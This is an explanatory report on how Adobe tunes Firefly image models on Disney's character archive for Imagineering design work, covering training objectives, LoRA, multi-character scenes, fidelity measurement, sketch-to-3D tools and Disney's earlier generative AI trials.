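In June 2026, Axios gave one explanation for these choices, describing the Adobe project as evidence that Disney will use generative AI "when it can control how its intellectual property is used and protected". The project fits this explanation well because Disney's own staff write the prompts and can review pictures before they leave the company.

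The OpenAI agreement fits less well because members of the public would have written the prompts, on a service that OpenAI ran. Disney would still have had some control because it chose the characters, left out performers' faces and voices, and could select which videos to stream on Disney+. But it could not have agreed to Sora if it had insisted on the control it has with Adobe.

The TikTok agreement is a weak test because it isn't clearly about generative AI, but it suggests that Disney can tolerate people outside the company using its characters in ways it hasn't planned. Creators decide what to do with an excerpt from *Cars*, although Disney supplies the material and decides what goes into its own app.

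Disney's response to AI companies depends more on whether they have permission to use its characters than on how much control it keeps. It has made agreements with OpenAI, TikTok and Adobe, but accuses Midjourney, MiniMax and Google of using its characters without permission. Disney seems willing to give up a good deal of control if a company asks first and offers something in return. Singer's statement about Midjourney supports this reading, though a lawyer for the studios has every reason to present them as reasonable.

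Imagineering was a Foundry customer before Disney announced the OpenAI deal, so Disney already wanted private models for its designers while it was preparing to let the public generate Mickey Mouse. The Adobe alliance was therefore not a retreat after Sora failed.

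## How Adobe retrains its models on Disney's characters

Deep tuning is Adobe's extensive retraining of a Firefly model on a client's material. Adobe has explained fairly openly how it does this for Foundry clients in general, but it has published much less about how it did this for Disney.

### From Disney's archive to a finished model

Elsakr gave VentureBeat the fullest description of the process when discussing the launch. Adobe's staff first work out with the client which material the model needs. After a secure transfer, they tag the material, feed it to the base model and start a new training run. Adobe's page for prospective clients also lists a check on the client's IP at the start and repeated rounds of review and retuning at the end.

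What is public about Disney comes mainly from Adobe's June announcement and a longer piece in which Adobe describes Imagineering's use of Foundry.

| Step | Foundry clients in general | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the material | Adobe's specialists and the client select it together | Imagineering's design catalogue, including *Frozen*, *Moana*, *Lilo & Stitch*, *Cars* and Mickey & Friends |
| Check the rights | The client contributes what it owns or has a licence to use | Adobe calls the assets "licensed and proprietary" |
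| Transfer and tag | Secure transfer, then tagging | No details |
| Resume training | Adobe retrains a Firefly model and gives the client's material extra weight | Adobe calls the models "deeply tuned"; the weight is undisclosed |
| Review and retune | Several rounds, with the client judging the output | No details |
| Put the model to use | Through Adobe's apps and the client's own systems | In the Adobe tools that Imagineers already use |

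Choosing the material takes judgement, because an archive also contains ideas that Disney rejected. Early drawings for *Frozen* show Elsa as a villain with short dark hair. If they were used for training under the same tag as the final design, the model might blend the two designs.

Adobe hasn't described how it tags pictures for Foundry, but its instructions for Custom Models, the cheaper self-service product, give an idea of the work. Adobe's *Best practices for training custom models* tells users to list a character's permanent attributes, such as brown hair, and to leave out changeable ones, such as an object in the character's hand. It also tells them to remove distractions, such as a hat, that they don't want the model to learn. For Stitch, a user would list his blue fur but not his ukulele. If he holds the ukulele in most of the training pictures, the model may add it even when the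 designer doesn't ask for it.

Even features of Disney's characters that seem permanent can change over time. Elsa's dress changes between films, and Disney's artists drew Mickey's eyes as plain black ovals until the late 1930s. Someone has to label the versions, or an Imagineer who asks for Mickey may get a blend of designs from several decades.

Elsakr called the training step "continuous pre-training". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very broad collection of pictures, and Adobe resumes it with the client's material added. She also spoke of "going back in time", which could mean that Adobe starts from a copy of Firefly saved before the final stages of its training, but could equally be a figure of speech. SiliconANGLE reported that Adobe then "overweights" the client's material to bring out the distinctive parts of a brand.

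VentureBeat also wrote that a client's data often "expands the parameters of Firefly". Engineers set the number of parameters when they design a network, so more data doesn't add any by itself. Adobe's engineers may enlarge the network for some clients, or the phrase may just mean that the model learns more.

In the review rounds, clients assess the general quality of the output, how well it fits the brand and whether it is ready for real work. Adobe also offers to update models once they are in use. Disney will probably need this, since a new *Frozen* film could give Elsa clothes that are missing from the model's training data.

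### The training objective

Adobe's accounts of Foundry include no formula for noise estimation in diffusion training, so the textbook version follows.

Let x be a training picture, stored as a long list of numbers, and let c be its caption. The training software picks a noise level t at random and draws random noise ε, a list as long as x. It mixes the two:

zₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here zₜ is the noisy picture, and αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t rises. The picture is almost clean when αₜ is close to 1 and almost all noise when αₜ is close to 0.

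The network f, whose parameters are θ, receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and returns an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖² ]

The part inside the square brackets is the error on one picture, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real noise and the estimated noise. E stands for the average of that error over all the pictures, captions, noise levels and noise that the software might pick.

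The network learns features such as ears and gloves from the pictures, since the formula has no terms for them. When noise covers most of Mickey's head, the network can separate the noise from the drawing only if its parameters, θ, capture what the head should look like. Repeated training on pictures of Mickey pushes θ towards round ears, because predicting foreshortened ones produces larger errors.

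Many image models apply this exercise to a compressed version of the picture, and some estimate a closely related quantity instead of the noise. These variants save computing power or improve the results, but the basic idea is the same.

To give Disney's material extra weight, a developer can split the loss in two. Let D(θ) be the average loss on Disney's pictures and G(θ) the average loss on general ones:

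L(θ) = w · D(θ) + (1 − w) · G(θ)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model learns nothing new about Disney, and at 1 it trains only on Disney's pictures. The developer can apply the weight by sampling Disney's pictures more often, or by sampling them in proportion to their share of the data and multiplying their errors. Both methods give the same loss on average, but sampling more often usually makes training smoother.

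Elsakr didn't say what share of the training uses a client's material. She did say that Adobe gives it more weight, which suggests that the training data still includes general pictures, since otherwise there would be nothing to weigh it against.

### An invented example

Suppose Disney supplies 200,000 pictures, Adobe has 100 million general ones, and the training software picks a picture 50 million times. These figures are made up because neither company has published the real ones.

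If the software drew from the whole pile at random, Disney's pictures would make up only 0.2% of the draws. Each would come up about 0.5 times on average, so many would never come up. If a fifth of the draws come from Disney instead, its 200,000 pictures get 10 million draws, an average of 50 each. The other 40 million draws go to 100 million general pictures, an average of 0.4 each. At least 60 million general pictures don't appear in this run, although the base model may have learned from them in its original training.

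The table shows other choices for the same run.

| Disney's share of the draws | Average draws per Disney picture | Average draws per general picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (no extra weight) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 5 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 50 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.1 |

These averages don't show how much the characters differ. If 40,000 of the pictures show Mickey, he gets 2 million draws at a share of 20%, while a minor character with 100 pictures gets 5,000. Adobe could give that character extra weight too, but each of the 100 pictures would then be drawn even more often.

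### Memorising and forgetting

A model that trains on the same picture too many times can memorise it. The noise added to the picture differs each time, but the picture stays the same, so the network can reduce its loss by storing it in its parameters. Researchers have recovered near copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, mostly pictures that appeared many times in its training data.

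Duplicates make this worse. If Disney's archive held 20 scans of one castle poster, the model in the example would train on that poster about 1,000 times. Removing near-identical pictures before training is an easy precaution.

A model that reproduces its training data would mostly be copying Disney's own work, so the harm is less obvious than when a public AI service reproduces a stranger's. An Imagineer who wants new ideas for a hotel entrance could get an old entrance back without recognising it. The model could also show a memorised drawing of an unannounced ride to an employee who wasn't supposed to know about it.

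Too much weight on Disney's pictures also causes forgetting, which means the model gets worse at other subjects. It uses the same parameters for every subject, so a change that improves its pictures of Lightning McQueen can worsen its pictures of an ordinary street. The model might give every wet pavement the gloss of a *Cars* background, or turn an anonymous crowd into Disney characters. Including general pictures in the training data limits this damage because the loss rises whenever the model gets worse at them.

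Developers can watch for both problems by keeping some pictures out of training. If the loss keeps falling on the Disney pictures used in training but starts to rise on the held-back ones, the model is probably memorising. A rising loss on held-back general pictures is a sign of forgetting. Adobe hasn't published such results for any Disney model.

Elsakr expects some companies to keep three versions of Firefly: a Foundry model for most projects, a Custom Model for single characters or styles, and ordinary Firefly. The ordinary version would be for teams that want a model "less encumbered by corporate knowledge", in VentureBeat's paraphrase.

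### Light fine-tuning with LoRA

A developer can teach a model to draw one more character without retraining the whole model. The popular method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021 for language models and developers of image models soon adopted.

A network stores many of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. One matrix W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Full retraining may change every one of them. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction, which it builds from two much smaller matrices:

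W′ = W + B · A

W′ is the matrix that the tuned model uses. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many as W contains. The developer chooses the rank of the correction, which is 16 here.

The small rank also limits the correction, which can change the output of that part of the network in only 16 independent directions out of a possible 4,096. This is often enough for one character or drawing style. A developer can raise the rank, but this takes more computing power.

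An advantage of LoRA over deep tuning is that switching off the correction restores the original model exactly. While the correction is on, the model can still memorise its examples or distort other subjects, especially if it has trained on very few pictures.

Adobe describes Custom Models as fine-tuned but does not say whether they use LoRA. According to Adobe's *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)*, users can train a model on an illustration style, a photographic style or a character by uploading only 10 to 30 images. Adobe recommends separate models for different characters, styles and colour palettes.

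Disney could presumably afford thousands of these small models, one for each character. They would be much cheaper than a Foundry model and easier to replace when a character's design changes. Adobe's case for deep tuning therefore depends on how the two approaches compare when several characters appear in the same picture.

### Several characters in one picture

Elsakr told FastForward, in *Adobe now lets every company bring its own branding to Firefly models*, that customers had found single-concept models too limited. She quoted them as saying, "I need you to understand my whole world". For Disney, that world includes how tall Olaf is beside Elsa and which characters belong in Arendelle, the kingdom where they live. Adobe advertises Foundry models as having "semantic understanding across multiple creative concepts".

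A designer who follows Adobe's advice on Custom Models ends up with one model for Elsa and another for Olaf, but none that has learned both. With LoRA, a developer could try adding the two corrections together:

W′ = W + B₁ · A₁ + B₂ · A₂

The first pair of matrices was trained on Elsa and the second on Olaf, each without the other present. Both corrections now act on the whole picture, so Elsa's may change Olaf's face and his may change her dress.

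Image models have another difficulty with crowded scenes. Many use cross-attention to connect words in the prompt with parts of the picture. For each small patch, the network gives every word a weight, and the weights add up to one. In the middle of Stitch, most of the weight should go to "Stitch". When the prompt also names Elsa and Moana, more words share the same total, and the patch may draw partly on the wrong character, so the designer could get a Stitch with Elsa's blonde braid.

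Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms this problem. *MultiCompose* (2026) reports that when separately tuned subjects are active at once with no limits on where each may act, their attention overlaps, and the subjects lose their identity or end up with each other's clothes and props. The paper's method keeps subjects apart by first working out where each will stand, then applying each tuned model only inside that subject's region. A change to the fine-tuning also helps the model attach the right clothes and objects to each subject. The method beat existing ones on older measures and on a new test, but the researchers designed that test themselves.

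*PSR* (2025) found that models trained to handle several subjects at once still produce subjects that don't resemble the reference pictures, and sometimes leave a subject out. It attributed part of this to poor training examples, and used a model that is good at single subjects to generate better examples with several. Adobe might need to do something similar, because Disney's archive probably has few pictures of Elsa with Stitch.

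Other researchers have improved crowded scenes without retraining the model on the characters. The method in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Concept Adaptive Blending for High-Fidelity Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2025) needs one reference picture for each subject and no tuning. It changes only each subject's region, so the background stays intact. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026) adds a separate pathway for the subjects' appearance to MS-Diffusion, an existing system for scenes with several subjects. In the paper's example pictures, the addition recovered fine details of both subjects that MS-Diffusion alone tended to lose, though such examples are weaker evidence than a count of errors over many scenes.

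These studies support Adobe's criticism of single-concept models, at least when a developer combines the models crudely. They give less support to Adobe's solution, since two of the methods avoid further tuning and *MultiCompose* works with separately tuned subjects. Disney might get decent group pictures from a cheaper system that keeps each character in a separate region of the image.

Separate regions are harder to assign when characters touch, though. If Lilo hugs Stitch, the software has to assign each part of the area where they overlap to one of them. A deep-tuned model could learn from pictures of the two hugging, and Disney presumably has many. Only Adobe and its clients can compare the two approaches on a Foundry model, because the models are private.

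### How to measure character fidelity

The cheapest test is a similarity score. A separate network, called an encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content. If u is the list for a generated Mickey and v the list for an approved drawing, the usual score is

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, makes the score depend only on their direction. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

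*MIBE* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 as typical encoders for this purpose. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match pictures with captions. They are good at detecting that a picture shows a cartoon mouse in red shorts, but captions rarely mention the number of fingers. DINOv2 was trained on pictures without captions and tends to be more sensitive to shape and texture. Even so, an extra finger may hardly change the score because it covers a tiny part of the picture.

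A high score can also be a bad sign, because a model that has memorised the approved drawing and reproduces it exactly gets a perfect 1, even if the prompt was for Mickey on a bicycle. Testers therefore also have to check whether the picture matches the prompt.

Some evaluations use face recognition to match each person in a generated picture with a reference photograph. This makes sense for actors, but software for human faces is unlikely to work well on Stitch. Other evaluations use models that predict which pictures people will prefer, but people can easily prefer an attractive picture of Elsa even if her nose is wrong.

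Tests with one character can also make a model look better than it is. If a hypothetical model gets any single character right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every character right in about 86% of pictures with three characters (0.95³) and about 77% of pictures with five. Interference between the characters would lower these figures further.

Researchers have started to build tests for such scenes because, as *MIBE* points out, earlier tests mostly covered one or two subjects. The benchmark in *MultiCompose* scores three things: whether each subject keeps its identity, whether it has the clothes and objects specified in the prompt, and how often these are misplaced. The benchmark in *PSR* has seven sets of tasks and scores pictures on subject consistency, visual appeal and agreement with the prompt.

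Developers can use these scores to compare two versions of a model, but not to determine whether a drawing is safe for a sculptor to build from. Disney needs its own artists to judge that. Animation studios have long used model sheets, which show a character from several angles with the approved proportions. A reviewer can compare a generated picture with the sheet and count the mistakes. The fairest version of this test would mix the model's pictures with human drawings and pictures from a general model, without telling the reviewers which is which.

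Adobe may well do something like this in its review rounds, but it hasn't published a similarity score, an error rate or a blind comparison for Disney's models. Outsiders have no way to check the "franchise-accurate" pictures it promised Imagineers in June or the "pixel-perfect" output it advertised when it launched Foundry.

### What the models learned from besides Disney's archive

Several accounts of the project leave out the base model. The Main Street Mouse's *Walt Disney Imagineering Is Bringing AI Into Attraction Design* says Foundry "is trained only on" Imagineering's design catalogue. Particle.news' *Disney Imagineering Teams With Adobe to Use Firefly Foundry for Park Design* also says it is trained exclusively on Disney's archive.

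Adobe tunes its existing Firefly models on Disney's content, though its wording can suggest that it builds new models from that content alone. In June the company called its product "a custom model built on Imagineering's own design catalog". Earlier in the same announcement it wrote that the models "can be built on top of" Firefly, which leaves some room for doubt. Its longer piece on Imagineering says they are built on top of Firefly, without the "can be", and Disney has also described starting with a general base and then customising it. In January, Adobe had said that Foundry deeply tunes Firefly models with the owner's content.

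The phrase "world knowledge" adds to the confusion. Elsakr used "all the world's knowledge" to mean what Firefly had already learned about everything from bricks to faces. In the November announcement, "unique world knowledge" means details of Disney's fictional worlds, such as characters and environments. Manfredi repeated the November phrase without explaining the base model, so a reader could easily think it covered all of the training.

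When an Imagineer generates a picture of Elsa outside a hotel in the rain, her face should come mostly from Disney's material, while the rain on the pavement probably comes more from the licensed pictures Adobe used to train Firefly. No one can divide the finished picture neatly between the two sources, because training on each changed the same parameters.

### Is Disney's library too small?

The film studio Lionsgate made a similar deal before Disney, agreeing in September 2024 to let Runway, which makes AI video generators, train a private model on its films. Meyer (2024) called the deal groundbreaking in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*. Ray Wang of Constellation Research overlooked this precedent when he told FastForward a year later that Foundry does heavy tuning "which other models don't do".

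By then the Lionsgate precedent was in trouble. In September 2025, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported that Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 film and television titles hadn't been enough for the studio's plans. An unnamed person familiar with the situation called the library "too small to create a model" and added, "In fact, the Disney catalog is too small to create a model."

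Lionsgate's spokesman replied that the studio was still pursuing AI on "several fronts as planned" and that the Runway deal wasn't exclusive. Lionsgate intended to use tools from Runway and other companies before and after filming. Runway's spokesman didn't respond.

Taken literally, the source's remark is about creating a model from scratch, and in that sense it is probably right. A hundred 90-minute films contain about 13 million frames, but films run at 24 frames a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Taking one frame from each second leaves 540,000, many of which show the same few characters in the same rooms. These frames would teach a model little about things the films never show.

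Starting from a base model deals with this version of the objection, but it can't be Adobe's whole answer. Lionsgate's private model also had a base, since it was a variant of Runway's main model, according to TheWrap.

Lionsgate's ambitions seem to have been a large part of the problem. Its vice chairman, Michael Burns, had boasted that he could have AI turn one of the studio's action franchises into an anime film in three hours. Two people familiar with the project told TheWrap that one custom model with a limited library couldn't support work on that scale, but they didn't blame Runway's model itself. PetaPixel's *Movie Studio Lionsgate is Struggling to Make AI-Generated Films With Runway* (2025) made a broader claim than TheWrap's sources, that the library was too small for the AI to produce "quality content" at all.

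An AI expert quoted in the article said that a production needs a model that can handle muscles, physics and lighting in thousands of different shots. Even Google's Veo 3, which had far more video to learn from, struggled to render lip movements consistently, the expert added. More data might have helped Lionsgate, but it clearly wasn't all the studio lacked. Some of its other difficulties concerned actors' rights, and a larger library wouldn't have solved those.

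The partnership continued, and in June 2026 Lionsgate bought a stake in Runway. The companies also announced short AI-generated series based on existing Lionsgate franchises, which they didn't name (Chitwood, 2026, *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*). The plan shows that Lionsgate still wants to make things with Runway, but it isn't evidence that the original private model worked. Video generators had also improved a good deal in the meantime.

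Imagineering needs something easier than a film. A concept picture has to be right only once, from one angle, and a designer can discard it and try again. The characters don't have to speak or keep the same face through two minutes of movement. Jonathan Yunger, who runs the AI film company Arcana Labs, told TheWrap that AI was most effective for jobs like changing backgrounds and modelling particular sets. Drawing a hotel lobby in the style of *Moana* is much closer to those jobs than to Burns's three-hour film.

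For well-known characters, 70 years of park designs, added to Firefly's existing training, should be plenty for this kind of picture. Results for minor characters are less certain, because the base model can't supply the back of a costume that Disney's artists rarely drew. The film work planned with StudioLAB may require the models to keep a character consistent across many frames, and Lionsgate's experience is a more serious warning for that work.

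## What the models do in park design, film and sports

Adobe has announced three tools for Imagineering: one that turns sketches into finished pictures, one that draws Disney's characters and settings, and one that turns flat pictures into 3D prototypes. Designers would use all three early in a project. The plans for film and sports are much vaguer.

Disney and Adobe have shown little of what the models produce. Blooloop's *Imagineering and Adobe create AI models to shape Disney theme park experiences* includes two released pictures, one of a ride seat with floral patterns next to its reference sketch and one of teacup ride vehicles in sketched and digital versions. Theme Park Insider's *Here is how Disney is using AI in theme park design* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a demonstration at Imagineering's headquarters in Glendale, California, several weeks before the June announcement.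 It is the best outside account of the tools, although Disney presumably chose what to demonstrate.

### From a sketch to concept art

The sketch-to-image model turns a rough hand drawing into what Adobe calls "fully rendered 2D concept art", with colour, light and materials. Adobe expects designers to use it to explore dozens of directions.

A designer can specify a shape more precisely with a sketch than with a text prompt. Given the prompt "teacup ride vehicle with a high back and a curled handle", the model may put the handle in a different place in every picture, but a few pencil lines fix its position.

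The best-known published method for steering an image model with a drawing is ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). They froze the parameters of a finished diffusion model and made a copy of part of its network. They then trained the copy to process a drawing and added its output to the original network's at every step of noise removal. For one block of the network, the calculation is

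y = F(x; θ) + Z₂( F(x + Z₁(s); θ′) )

F is the block, x is its usual input and y is its output. s is the sketch, converted into numbers the network can use. θ is the set of frozen parameters, and θ′ is the copy's set, which training adjusts. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose parameters all start at zero.

Because of those zeros, the second term is zero when training begins, and the model draws exactly as well as before. Training then gradually increases the sketch's influence. If the connecting layers started with random values, they would add noise to a model that had cost a lot to train.

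ControlNet learns from pairs of drawings and finished pictures. The researchers made scribbles for training by using software to trace the edges in finished pictures and distort the tracings. Disney may have real pairs, since an Imagineer's sketch often leads to a painting of the same thing, but these would match less closely. If the artist moved a door when painting the scene, training on that pair would weaken the link between where a designer draws a door and where it appears in the generated picture.

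Users can usually adjust how closely the model follows the drawing, which amounts to multiplying the second term by a number between 0 and 1. The sketch has no effect at 0, while at 1 the model may copy even a wobble in the pencil line into the handrail.

Newer image models need fewer added components. FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025, divides both the supplied sketch and the new picture into patches and processes them together, so every new patch can use information from any part of the sketch. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit has accepted edge drawings and depth maps directly since its September 2025 version. A designer can also ask models like these in words for a taller handle and keep most of the picture unchanged.

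Adobe's standard Firefly has let users copy the layout of a picture they provide since 2024. Adobe has not said whether Disney's model uses the same feature, something like ControlNet, or another method.

The lines in a sketch are ambiguous whatever method is used. A curve on the side of a teacup could be a seam, a shadow or the edge of a door. A human illustrator can ask which it is, but an image model will normally render one of the three in full detail. It may also turn a note in the margin into an ornament. If the designer got the perspective wrong, a model that follows the sketch closely will keep the mistake and add realistic detail.

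### Pictures of characters and their worlds

The custom image model generates what Adobe calls "creative assets" for the franchises in Imagineering's catalogue. An asset could be a character, a prop, a wall pattern or a whole street. Adobe hasn't said what the input is, but it's presumably a written prompt and perhaps a reference picture.

Theme Park Insider reported that the system can also access Imagineering's digital library of characters and environments. This may be a loose description of training, or it may mean that the system can find existing files as well as generate new ones. Using an existing file is safer when a suitable one exists, because someone has to check a generated drawing of Stitch for details such as the shape of his ears, which are already right in an approved one. A designer who needs a standard Stitch for a sign is better off using the library, and generating a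 picture only if the library doesn't have the one they need, such as Stitch as a lifeguard on a cruise ship.

A drawing can be accurate to the films and still be useless for a park, a less obvious failure than wrong fingers or mixed-up costumes. Olaf's head can come off his body in *Frozen*, but a mechanical Olaf needs something to hold his head up. Elsa's ice palace has no wheelchair ramps or fire exits. A model trained only on the films would tend to leave out such supports, ramps and exits, which is a good reason to train it on Imagineering's park designs too.

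### From a flat picture to a 3D prototype

The 3D tool turns 2D renderings and design concepts into what Adobe calls "detailed 3D prototypes". Designers are supposed to use these to plan builds, estimate materials and coordinate with engineers before construction starts.

A single picture doesn't contain enough information to fix a 3D shape. In a simple camera, a point X metres to the right, Y metres up and Z metres away appears in the picture at

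u = f · X / Z and v = f · Y / Z

where f depends on the lens. If X, Y and Z all double, u and v stay the same. A two-metre teacup can therefore look exactly like a one-metre teacup at half the distance. More generally, each point in the picture could lie anywhere along a line running away from the camera, and the picture contains nothing at all about surfaces that face the other way.

Size errors are expensive because they compound across dimensions. A prototype that is 10% too large in every direction has 21% too much surface area (1.1²) and 33% too much volume (1.1³). It would look fine on screen, but an estimate of paint or fibreglass based on it would be about a fifth too high.

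Software that converts pictures to 3D uses the objects it was trained on to fill in what a picture doesn't show. It can reconstruct the back of a mug because most mugs are alike. Meta's *SAM 3D* (2025) reconstructs objects from one photograph, and people preferred its results to those of earlier systems by at least five to one. This is good evidence that the shapes look right, but people can't judge by eye whether a seat is four centimetres too narrow. The back of a new ride vehicle is also harder to reconstruct than the back of a mug, because it might have features the photograph doesn't show, such as a door.

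Extra views help a great deal. A designer could draw the vehicle from the front, side and back, or have the image model generate the missing views. But generated views may contradict each other, for example by showing three bolts on a wheel in one picture and four in the next.

Even an accurate prototype lacks details that a construction model needs. Software of this kind often produces a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles. The mesh of a teacup describes its outer shape but not the thickness of its wall, the steel frame inside or the bolts that hold it to the floor. Engineers work with computer-aided design (CAD) models, which record the exact dimensions of each part, the permitted deviations and how the parts join.

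In its June announcement, Adobe promised to speed up the whole process from sketches to "construction-quality CAD models", but none of the three tools it listed produces such a model. Someone at Disney or a contractor presumably still has to build the CAD model, using the prototype as a guide.

### An invented ride vehicle, from pencil to engineering review

Suppose an Imagineer wants a four-seat canoe for a *Moana* ride, with an outrigger (a float held out to one side by poles). The ride and the mistakes in this example are hypothetical.

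She draws the canoe in pencil, seen from the left. The outrigger is on the far side, so the hull hides most of it. She adds a child standing beside the canoe for scale. At this stage she makes every decision, including whether to have a canoe at all.

The sketch-to-image model returns twelve pictures. She throws away nine because the safety bar across the riders' laps has become a paddle. She and the art director then choose one of the other three. The choice is hard because all three look finished. People can see that a pencil sketch is open to change, but they may treat a polished picture as a settled design and stop questioning the shape of the hull.

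Next she uses the custom image model to add decoration to the sail and carvings to the front of the canoe. The spiral on the sail turns the wrong way, and an artist who knows the film notices when comparing it with the approved design. If nobody noticed, the mistake could reach the sculptors or painters, since the engineers would have no reason to check it.

The 3D tool then builds a prototype of the canoe from the chosen picture. The prototype has no outrigger because the picture barely showed it. A 3D modeller notices this as soon as he turns the canoe around, and adds the outrigger by hand.

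He also sets the size, but makes his own mistake by taking the 1.2-metre figure beside the canoe for an adult of 1.75 metres. The canoe should be 3.6 metres long and comes out at 5.25 metres. Everything is enlarged by the same factor, so the proportions still look right. The materials estimate is more than twice what it should be, and someone in the budget department questions the amount of fibreglass.

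Once the size is corrected, engineers review the canoe. They check its weight and balance, whether the bar holds both a small child and a large adult, how far riders can reach, and how riders would get out if the ride stopped. They find that the outrigger would hit a wall on the tightest bend. A person then has to choose between a wider building, a gentler bend and a shorter outrigger, weighing the cost of each against the look of the canoe.

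The designer picks the shorter outrigger and goes back to her sketch. The new pictures take an afternoon instead of a few weeks, but the engineers' second review may take as long as their first.

### Do months of work become days?

Imagineering's Kyle Laughlin told Axios in June that Foundry removes much of the "back and forth" and turns months of work into days. Axios paraphrased the claim about time savings and did not name a project or specify which tasks he was comparing. Neither Disney nor Adobe has published measurements to support the claim.

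Laughlin's claim is plausible for concept pictures. Suppose a design goes through eight rounds, each with one day of drawing and five working days of waiting for comments. That makes 48 working days, or more than two months. If the designer and the art director generate pictures together until they agree, they might get through eight rounds in two days. Most of the saving comes from waiting less, so it depends on the art director having two days free.

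Checking the results also takes time. A designer who generates a thousand versions of a chair and looks at each for ten seconds needs almost three hours to see them all. Scribendi's *Dear Disney* (2026), a critical newsletter, argues that generative AI typically doesn't speed up work because people spend even longer cleaning up after it. The newsletter gives no figures for Disney, and its information about the August panel where Disney discussed the tools came from another writer's essay. Still, a fair test of whether the tools save time would have to include the time spent on cleanup.

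Theme Park Insider similarly wrote that if the model gets something wrong, the Imagineer tells it so and tries again. The article doesn't report how many tries a usable picture takes, which would be more informative than the time needed to generate one picture.

Faster concept art has a limited effect on the opening date. If a project takes T months, concept art takes up a share p of that time and the new tools make it s times faster, the project takes

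T′ = T · (1 − p + p / s)

The table assumes a 60-month project and tools that cut 30 days of concept art work to one day. The shares are invented because Disney doesn't publish the real ones.

| Concept art's share of the project | New length of the project | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 10% | 54.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 20% | 48.4 months | 11.6 months |

These savings are upper limits, reached only if all other work waits for the concept art. In practice, engineers may study the site while artists are still drawing. Construction alone can take years, and generating images faster does not shorten it. Disney broke ground on the *Star Wars* land at Disneyland in April 2016 and opened it in May 2019.

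Even if the models save time, Disney might not use it to open rides sooner. In its longer article on Imagineering, Adobe promises teams "time to explore more great ideas". A designer might spend the saved weeks on forty more canoe designs, which may lead to a better canoe.

### How much Imagineers use the tools

Adobe's descriptions leave it unclear how far Imagineering has progressed. In January 2026, Adobe (2026) listed Imagineering among the brands "already working with" Foundry on complex media production, but five months later it wrote that Imagineers "will soon" use the models. The two November texts also differ, with "already using" in one and "experimenting" in the other.

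The phrase "already using" in the Adobe release links to the June announcement, where the same tools were still to come, so the link adds no evidence that anything had changed since. The release names the sketch-to-image model and the custom image model, while Elsakr's post names only the sketch-to-image model. Neither mentions the 3D tool. It may be less far along, or it may also be in use, since both sources introduce their examples with "including".

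Theme Park Insider's visit shows that a working system existed by the spring. Its reporter described sketches becoming 2D art and then 3D models. The most likely explanation for the changing language is that a research group has had working versions for some time, while designers on ordinary projects are still waiting for them or just starting to try them. Disney hasn't said how many of its Imagineers use the models in a normal week.

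### Disney's earlier AI trials in films

Disney has already tried to use generative AI in films, with poor results. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on two attempts, which Gizmodo summarised in *Disney’s Attempts to Experiment With Generative AI Have Already Hit Major Hurdles*.

For the live-action *Moana*, Disney planned to have Dwayne Johnson's cousin, Tanoai Reed, stand in for him in a few shots. The AI company Metaphysic would put Johnson's face on Reed's body so Johnson could spend fewer days on set. Disney and Metaphysic worked on the arrangement for 18 months, but none of these shots would appear in the finished film. Disney worried about the security of its data and about who would own a film that contained AI-generated parts.

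Cartoon Brew took the 18 months as a sign that Disney's interest was more than passing. That seems right, but the length of time also shows how much negotiation a few shots can require. Neither account cites the quality of Metaphysic's pictures as a problem.

For *Tron: Ares*, executives proposed an AI-generated character called Bit as a companion for Kevin Flynn, played by Jeff Bridges. A writer would give the model some background, the model would produce Bit's responses, and an actor would perform them. Disney was negotiating with unions at the time, and it dropped the idea after executives heard internally that the company "couldn't risk the bad publicity".

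Marvel, which Disney owns, used generative AI in the opening titles of its 2023 series *Secret Invasion*. Viewers heavily criticised the decision. Marvel later defended itself against accusations that it had used AI in early marketing for *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*.

In 2025 Disney's partner Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into the video game *Fortnite*, using an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got him to swear and use slurs. Epic fixed this within 30 minutes, according to Gizmodo, but by then people were sharing videos of it.

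### Post-production and visual effects at StudioLAB

Elsakr wrote that the first projects with StudioLAB will be custom models for post-production and visual effects. The companies have not named a film or released a shot. Sonia Doshi, a vice president at StudioLAB, said only that her team wants to expand "the toolbox for our storytellers".

Such a model could remove a safety wire and fill in the wall behind it, or extend a street beyond the edge of the set. General software can already do much of this. A model tuned on Disney's material would be most useful when the missing part belongs to a fictional place. For example, it could continue a street in Arendelle with the right roofs, while a general model might add houses from an ordinary Norwegian town.

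Adobe also has general tools that could serve as a starting point. Premiere's Generative Extend, available since 2025, works without a private Disney model and adds up to two seconds to a clip so that an editor can hold a shot longer.

A model has to be much more reliable to make film than concept art. A four-second shot at 24 frames a second has 96 frames. If a model got each frame right 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, only about 38% of such shots would be free of errors (0.99⁹⁶). Video models process frames together, so their mistakes are less independent. This reduces flicker, but a window drawn incorrectly can stay wrong for the whole shot.

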